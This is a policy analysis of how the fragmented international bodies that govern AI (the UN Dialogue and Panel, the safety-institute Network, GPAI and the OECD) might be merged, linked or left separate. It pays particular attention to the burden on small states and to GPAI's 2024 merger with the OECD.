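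Regional meetings can also reach people who never get to Geneva. López told the Global Network Initiative that the regional consultations had been especially effective because language barriers had kept out some groups, including indigenous peoples. Aneja and Gupta would also give regional hubs a continuing mandate and their own resources, so that the hubs could help set the Dialogue's priorities. The hubs would be worth having if they replaced some of the global meetings. Otherwise, small ministries would have more meetings to attend.

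### Shared tests and UN money

A country without a safety institute can still get evidence about AI in its languages if others include those languages in their tests. The Network's ten-language exercise of 2025 included Swahili, which gave Kenya results that would have cost it much more to produce alone. The exercise left out most African languages, whose speakers mostly live in countries outside the Network.

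According to South Centre, frontier developers made voluntary commitments in New Delhi, including one to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. Companies are to report their progress through existing mechanisms such as the Hiroshima Reporting Framework. This sensibly avoids creating another questionnaire, but a health ministry in Malawi would still be relying on the developer's own unchecked account of how well its model works in Chichewa.

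Britain's minister in Geneva, Seema Malhotra, said that her government was helping to build AI tools in more than 40 African languages. The speakers and researchers involved in that work could also help to test models. The Network could invite non-member countries to supply translators and reviewers for a joint exercise and give them the results in return. A government can find a few bilingual reviewers much sooner than it can build an institute, and the exercise would give it evidence that no company had selected.

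Most of the money for capacity-building has only been proposed. In New Delhi, Secretary-General Guterres called for a voluntary $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Ministers from Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the fund, as did South Centre in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Guterres was still pressing for the fund in July, and it does not seem to exist yet.

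UN agencies offer a great deal of help, but it is fragmented. A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that 66 UN entities were running 623 initiatives on AI capacity, of which only 87 involved more than one entity. The portfolio contained 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but just 152 entries for training and outcome reporting. An overworked official looking for a course therefore has to sort through many UN bodies, even though these are supposed to ease the burden of overlapping forums. The UN now lists its training and fellowships on a single website, which should at least shorten the search.

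The proposed fund is large enough to pay for participation in forums as well as computers. Divided equally among the Group of 77's 134 members, $3 billion would come to about $22 million each. One percent of that share, or $224,000, could pay for one or two specialists for a couple of years in many of these countries. Guterres's 2025 report on financing includes "engagement with international collaboration" among the things the fund should support. Donors may prefer to pay for a data centre because it is more visible, but governments that already receive as many invitations as they can handle need specialists more.

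## Whether to merge the bodies, link them or leave them separate

The simplest argument for merging some of the AI bodies is that a small foreign ministry would need fewer specialists if it had fewer meetings to attend. Governments could instead keep all the bodies and link what they produce, or leave them separate because several weak bodies may be safer than one that might fail. Each position rests on assumptions that may hold for one pair of bodies but not for another. The table uses the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report as an example.

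| Position | What has to be true | What it would mean for the two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | The bodies do much the same work; governments can agree on one mandate; members can't easily take their business elsewhere | One panel writes one report |
| Link | The products are compatible; somebody keeps the links up to date; users act on them | Two reports, with an agreed division of subjects |
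| Leave separate | The bodies make different mistakes; no single government can block them all; users can cope with several sources | Two reports, with no attempt to coordinate them |

### One body instead of several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looked at how governments had organised their work on trade, the environment and other subjects, and found good arguments for and against centralising AI governance.

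A central body has more influence. The WTO became so powerful that governments writing environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy has no equivalent body, and one treaty can undo the work of another. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction.

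A central body should also cost less, because one secretariat would replace several, delegates would make fewer trips, and separate bodies would no longer compete to hire the same machine-learning experts.

The third argument is that a single body stops governments from choosing whichever forum suits them. This seems the weakest argument for AI, because a merger removes only the forums that join it. The United States and China already settle some AI matters directly with each other, and either could found another organisation. Cihon and colleagues also point out that changing forums can do good. Supporters of a landmine ban got their treaty by moving to a new forum.

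One argument against centralisation is that negotiations among many countries can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree a 38 percent cut. The two rounds differed in more than size, so the comparison is imperfect. But such talks also tend to be slower when a few states have far more at stake than the rest and when companies know more than governments do, and both are true of AI.

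Large bodies also tend to require less of their members. Negotiators removed most of the legal obligations from the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

The problem gets worse if every member has a veto. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government is 98 percent likely to accept a proposed text, whatever the others do. The chance that every member accepts it is 82 percent in a body of ten, the size of the Network, 39 percent in a body of 47, and 2 percent among all 193 UN member states. In practice diplomats rewrite a text until nobody objects, so vetoes probably produce more weak texts than failed ones. Voting lets a body act despite objections. The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel over American opposition, which a consensus body could not have done.

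The most serious objection to merging is that governments may be unable to replace a bad design. If a prominent central body fails, it can discredit later attempts, and if it survives without achieving much, it can block a better one. Cihon and colleagues call this "a fate worse than fragmentation". They reply that a central body should have a coherent set of subjects and built-in ways to change it, such as clauses that make it expire unless its members renew it. In the journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), they tested the argument on the possible development of machines that outperform people at every task, and reached the same conclusion. Their reply is a good one, but it supports merging two bodies that do the same job and gives little support to merging all of them.

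### GPAI's merger with the OECD

The only merger so far followed a failed negotiation. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran out in December 2023. According to GPAI's concept note for the merger (2024), members could not agree on a replacement and extended the old arrangement by six months. They could then either set up a secretariat outside the OECD or form a joint partnership with it. GPAI's executive council approved the final terms of the partnership on 26 June 2024 and gave ministers two days to object. The hosting arrangement was due to expire on 30 June. Without that deadline, GPAI and the OECD might well have remained separate.

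GPAI was also in trouble, which Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) traces to its structure, budget and purpose. Canada and France had designed it around centres in Montreal and Paris that organised the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership. Governments find it very hard to fund another government's centre, and uncertain funding led to frequent staff changes. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that GPAI should only help to carry it out. GPAI ended up with few useful products, while the OECD wrote a definition of AI and started work on tracking incidents.

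The note promised "reducing costs and duplication" and equal treatment for members outside the OECD. Two years later, the results are mixed.

| | Promised in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 44 countries at the start; open to others, including developing economies | 46 countries and the EU |
| Annual fee for members outside the OECD | EUR 20,000, down from EUR 54,000 | EUR 20,000 |
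| Experts | One community instead of two | More than 500 experts in one community |
| Output | Everything from policy analysis to practical tools | Mostly databases, analysis and toolkits, with pilot projects at the three centres |

GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 on its own. It reached 44 in 2024, mainly by adding the OECD countries that had stayed out, while the OECD's AI work gained Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The OECD (2024) said the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since, in February 2026, and Senegal is still the only African member.

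The entry conditions help explain this. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. Every existing member must then agree. A government with no AI specialists would struggle to nominate experts, even if it could afford the fee.

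The fee fell by 63 percent, but that is a poor measure of the total cost. Eight members outside the OECD pay EUR 160,000 a year between them, while Brookings estimates that any new international AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year. The OECD's core budget funds most of GPAI's secretariat, so OECD members pay part of what outside members save. Running one secretariat instead of two must also have saved money, but neither organisation seems to have published a figure.

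All GPAI members have the same rights within the partnership, and their nationals were to become eligible for jobs in its secretariat. But this equal treatment also has a limit, because GPAI's budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which OECD members adopt. India, which is not an OECD member, can help decide how GPAI spends its money but has no vote on the larger budget that supplies most of it.

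The change in output is harder to judge. All members must now approve a report by consensus before it can appear under the GPAI name. Experts may still publish other work under a related brand after members have had three weeks to comment, but the partnership won't pay for it. These rules protect governments from surprises and probably make the official reports more cautious.

The key projects that GPAI (2026) listed in February 2026 included the OECD's policy database, its catalogue of tools, the Reporting Framework, and studies of AI agents and of AI in agriculture. Much of this work continues or extends what the OECD was already doing. The ministers present praised the "success of the integrated partnership", but they were assessing their own organisation. In their statement they gave no measure of savings and named no project that the merger had made unnecessary.

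It isn't clear how much GPAI and the OECD duplicated each other's work before the merger. GPAI had four expert groups and the OECD had six. Going by their titles, the clearest overlap was between GPAI's group on data governance and the OECD's on data and privacy. GPAI also had a group on the future of work, and the OECD had groups on incidents and on computing and climate, none of which had an obvious counterpart in the other body. The merger looks more like a weak organisation joining the stronger one that already housed it than the removal of a duplicate.

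GPAI's merger with the OECD is a poor model for the other bodies, because the two already shared a building, a set of principles and most of their members. The Safety Report and the UN Panel have different hosts and different sources of authority. The OECD and the UN differ even more, since OECD members choose who joins them and the UN admits nearly every state. A merger under the OECD's membership rules would leave out China and most of Africa, while one under the UN's rules would require OECD governments to give up a selective group that works for them.

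The best candidates for merging are probably UN bodies, which already share a membership. For instance, if the ITU repeated its 2025 governance dialogue, folding it into the Global Dialogue would be sensible.

### Leaving the bodies as they are

Kerry and colleagues call efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature". They are objecting to a more ambitious idea than merging secretariats. Guterres and three founders of OpenAI have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to regulate the most advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that people who propose such models seldom examine in detail whether the models suit AI. It expected that some fragmentation was inevitable and that governments would have to reconcile several arrangements.

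Kerry and colleagues extend their comparison with the internet to its governance, in which loosely connected organisations, such as ICANN for domain names, maintain the technical rules without a central body. They concede that AI raises many more questions of public policy, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later. The comparison is most useful for technical matters, such as a common format for incident reports, and much less useful for deciding which models are too dangerous to release, because engineers can't settle that among themselves.

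Separate bodies can back each other up, and a government that refuses to take part in one can't stop the others. Cihon and colleagues cite a precedent from climate policy, a partnership led by the United States in Asia and the Pacific. Some researchers credit it with obtaining voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, while the UN talks were stuck. In AI, the Network can write testing guidance without China and the UN Panel can report without American support, whereas a single body containing both countries might have done neither.

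Yet separation also favours large states, which, as Cihon and colleagues point out, can send somebody to every meeting. The bodies may not come together quickly on their own, since the trade agreements that were combined in the WTO took decades to do so.

Kerry and colleagues would open the separate bodies to more participants, especially the organisations that write technical standards. This would help countries whose specialists have not been invited, but not those that lack specialists to send to the several bodies that have already invited them. Leaving the bodies as they are is therefore hard to defend on behalf of small states, even if merging them would be worse.

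Cihon and colleagues proposed regular reviews of whether a group of separate bodies is coping. A review would check whether the bodies' rules and findings contradict one another, whether the bodies take steps to complement each other, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's policy observatory or a UN coordinating board could run it, using surveys and an analysis of which bodies cite which. Neither seems to have taken this on. On present evidence, the AI bodies would do well at avoiding contradictions, mainly because they have few rules that could conflict, and moderately well at complementing each other. They would do worst at filling gaps, since no international body investigates AI incidents.

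### Maps, anchors and hooks

Supporters of linking want most of the benefits of a merger without having to negotiate one. Their first tool is a map of international AI governance, such as a French "cartography" of the field. The French work partly inspired a more elaborate method in *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly by the Partnership on AI and Microsoft.

The method sorts laws, codes and standards into a "stack" by how abstract they are, with international declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. The "map" is a grid with the stack's layers as rows and subjects such as transparency as columns. A crowded cell suggests duplication, and an empty one suggests a gap. An "anchor" is a document that others can build on, and a "hook" is one that connects an anchor to another part of the map.

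A document can be both an anchor and a hook. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Reporting Framework, which is an anchor for documents on identifying and managing risk and a hook when connected to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

An official might apply the method to the Reporting Framework, which belongs near the middle of the stack because it is more specific than the OECD's AI principles and less technical than an engineering standard. On the map, it appears under both risk and transparency. If the official's government is writing guidance on how companies should identify risks, it can start from the framework's questions instead of inventing new ones. For transparency, the official compares the framework's questions with the duties in the AI Act and marks each duty as covered, partly covered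 or missing. A company that sells in Europe can then reuse its answers for the covered duties and spend its time on the rest.

In the same exercise, the official would find almost nothing connecting a company's answers about testing to the results that safety institutes publish.

A link of this kind saves a company work but doesn't change its legal duties. Microsoft would benefit if governments built on the framework, because it already reports under it and must deal with many sets of rules. Microsoft's interest doesn't count against the method, but governments should choose the anchors themselves.

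Tanner, Belle and colleagues also summarise an April 2026 discussion of the method with anonymous participants. The participants saw the large number of documents as a natural result of AI's pace, and some thought that reconciling them burdened small organisations and public bodies most. They wanted maps that are kept up to date, since the landscape can change within a week. The stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Participants also warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as foundations that the word loses its meaning.

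One participant distinguished interoperability from compatibility. Two computer systems are interoperable if they can exchange information and use it. Two laws are compatible if a company can obey both, even if they require different things. People who confuse the two may present a political choice as a technical necessity. For example, agreeing on a format for incident reports is a technical matter, but deciding which incidents a company must report is political.

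The strongest objection to linking is that it adds work without removing any. Each map is one more document to read, and nobody is obliged to use a link. That seems true of some of these efforts. The best reply is to judge a link by the work it saves. Participants in the April discussion gave the example of a table that compares a national framework with the G7 code of conduct, an American risk framework and an international standard, and shows a firm that by meeting one it has largely met the others. The European Commission's plan to align its incident guidance with the OECD's reporting criteria would also save work, because a company could describe an incident only once. A map that only shows how many initiatives exist would save no work.

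### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

The UN has tried to link the bodies by bringing people together. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Amandeep Gill described the event as a "dialogue of dialogues" and officials said it would complement existing initiatives, not centralise them. Aneja and Gupta praise the organisers for asking participants beforehand which initiatives the Dialogue should build on and what it could add to them.

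The session with that name filled the last 90 minutes before the closing ceremony in Geneva. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the opening speakers were the president of Iceland, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups. Smith said that countries would make different choices but that everyone needed to avoid a patchwork of rules too complicated to navigate. Chima asked governments to build on two decades of internet governance rather than replace it.

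The moderator then asked Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, how the UN could help connect all these efforts. Ryder answered that the UN's advantage was the legitimacy it gets from having every country as a member. He admitted that the UN first had to make its own work coherent, and hoped it could be "a reference point and a gathering" for processes such as the G7 and the G20.

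This was candid, but it didn't describe a mechanism. None of the three opening speakers or four panellists spoke for the OECD, the G7 or the Network, whose work the UN would most need to connect with its own. In a more useful session, staff from each would say what they plan to publish in the next year and who else is working on it. Chatham House still sees value in the approach. Connecting existing initiatives can't offset the technological dominance of the United States and China, but it can strengthen other countries' position.

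### New York University's roadmap

The most detailed linking proposal came from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University in January 2026. Governments would negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single document with six annexes:

1. a framework for evaluating frontier models
2. a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
3. a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
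4. guidelines for governments' own use of AI
5. a mechanism for making national rules compatible
6. a paper on how the institutions should fit together

The last two annexes deal with linking the bodies. Under the fifth, the UN would set a minimum for what developers document and disclose, and offer templates for countries that want to recognise one another's procedures. It would leave technical standards to the organisations that already write them. Under the sixth, the Secretary-General would map the existing bodies, identify gaps in coordination, and set out three options: a council, a mechanism among UN agencies, or an observatory. Governments could later use the map to streamline the bodies.

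The other four annexes would create new texts. The first of them would have the UN Panel and national regulators develop a common framework for testing frontier models, although the Panel has no mandate to test anything. The Network already writes guidance on testing, so the framework could easily produce the duplication that the roadmap is supposed to reduce.

The Center on International Cooperation argues that subjects such as climate change and migration advanced only when governments gathered scattered initiatives into one framework. The climate record is more mixed, because a separate treaty on the ozone layer did much to limit warming gases. The Center also expects resistance from governments that have invested in the Hiroshima Process, and cites international tax, where a UN convention and a scheme run by the OECD and the G20 now compete. It suggests presenting the roadmap as a complement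 to those governments' work. They may not be reassured, because a council that describes how their bodies should fit together could later recommend closing one.

Timing is a more practical difficulty. The proposal allows six months to agree the outline, a year to develop the content and six months to negotiate the final text. If work started in January 2026, the final negotiations would begin in July 2027, two months after the New York Dialogue, and the text would be ready in January 2028. The first stage also seems to be behind schedule, since the co-chairs' areas of convergence from Geneva don't include the six annexes. Governments could still ask for the institutional paper alone, which would need no negotiation until somebody wanted to act on it.

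### The UN as coordinator

Several of these writers want the UN to coordinate existing bodies and stop creating new frameworks. Tanner and colleagues quote an expert who compared this role to an orchestra conductor's. In 2024, Brookings drew a similar lesson from GPAI and advised the UN to bring the existing networks together and to reuse an established body before building a new one. The General Assembly still created the Panel and the Dialogue a year later. The OECD gave the Dialogue similar advice.

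The advice is sound for definitions, reporting forms and testing methods, where a second version would mostly create extra work. But it was wrong about the Panel, which gave most countries their first formal role in a scientific assessment of AI. The UN should use existing bodies unless they can't admit the states that need to take part, and add one only then.

The UN would also struggle to coordinate the OECD, the G7 and the Network because it has no authority over them, and it already has trouble coordinating its own agencies. Even among willing governments, universal membership makes ambitious agreements harder to reach. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes the difficulty of getting all countries beyond the lowest common denominator.

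Useful coordination can be modest. Nobody needs authority over the OECD to publish a list of who is working on what, with dates and a contact for each project, and governments that belong to both the OECD and the UN could ask the OECD to contribute. The OECD already has much of the information and has the permanent staff to maintain it, whereas the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The OECD could therefore keep the list, and the UN could give countries outside the OECD a way to correct it and add what is missing.
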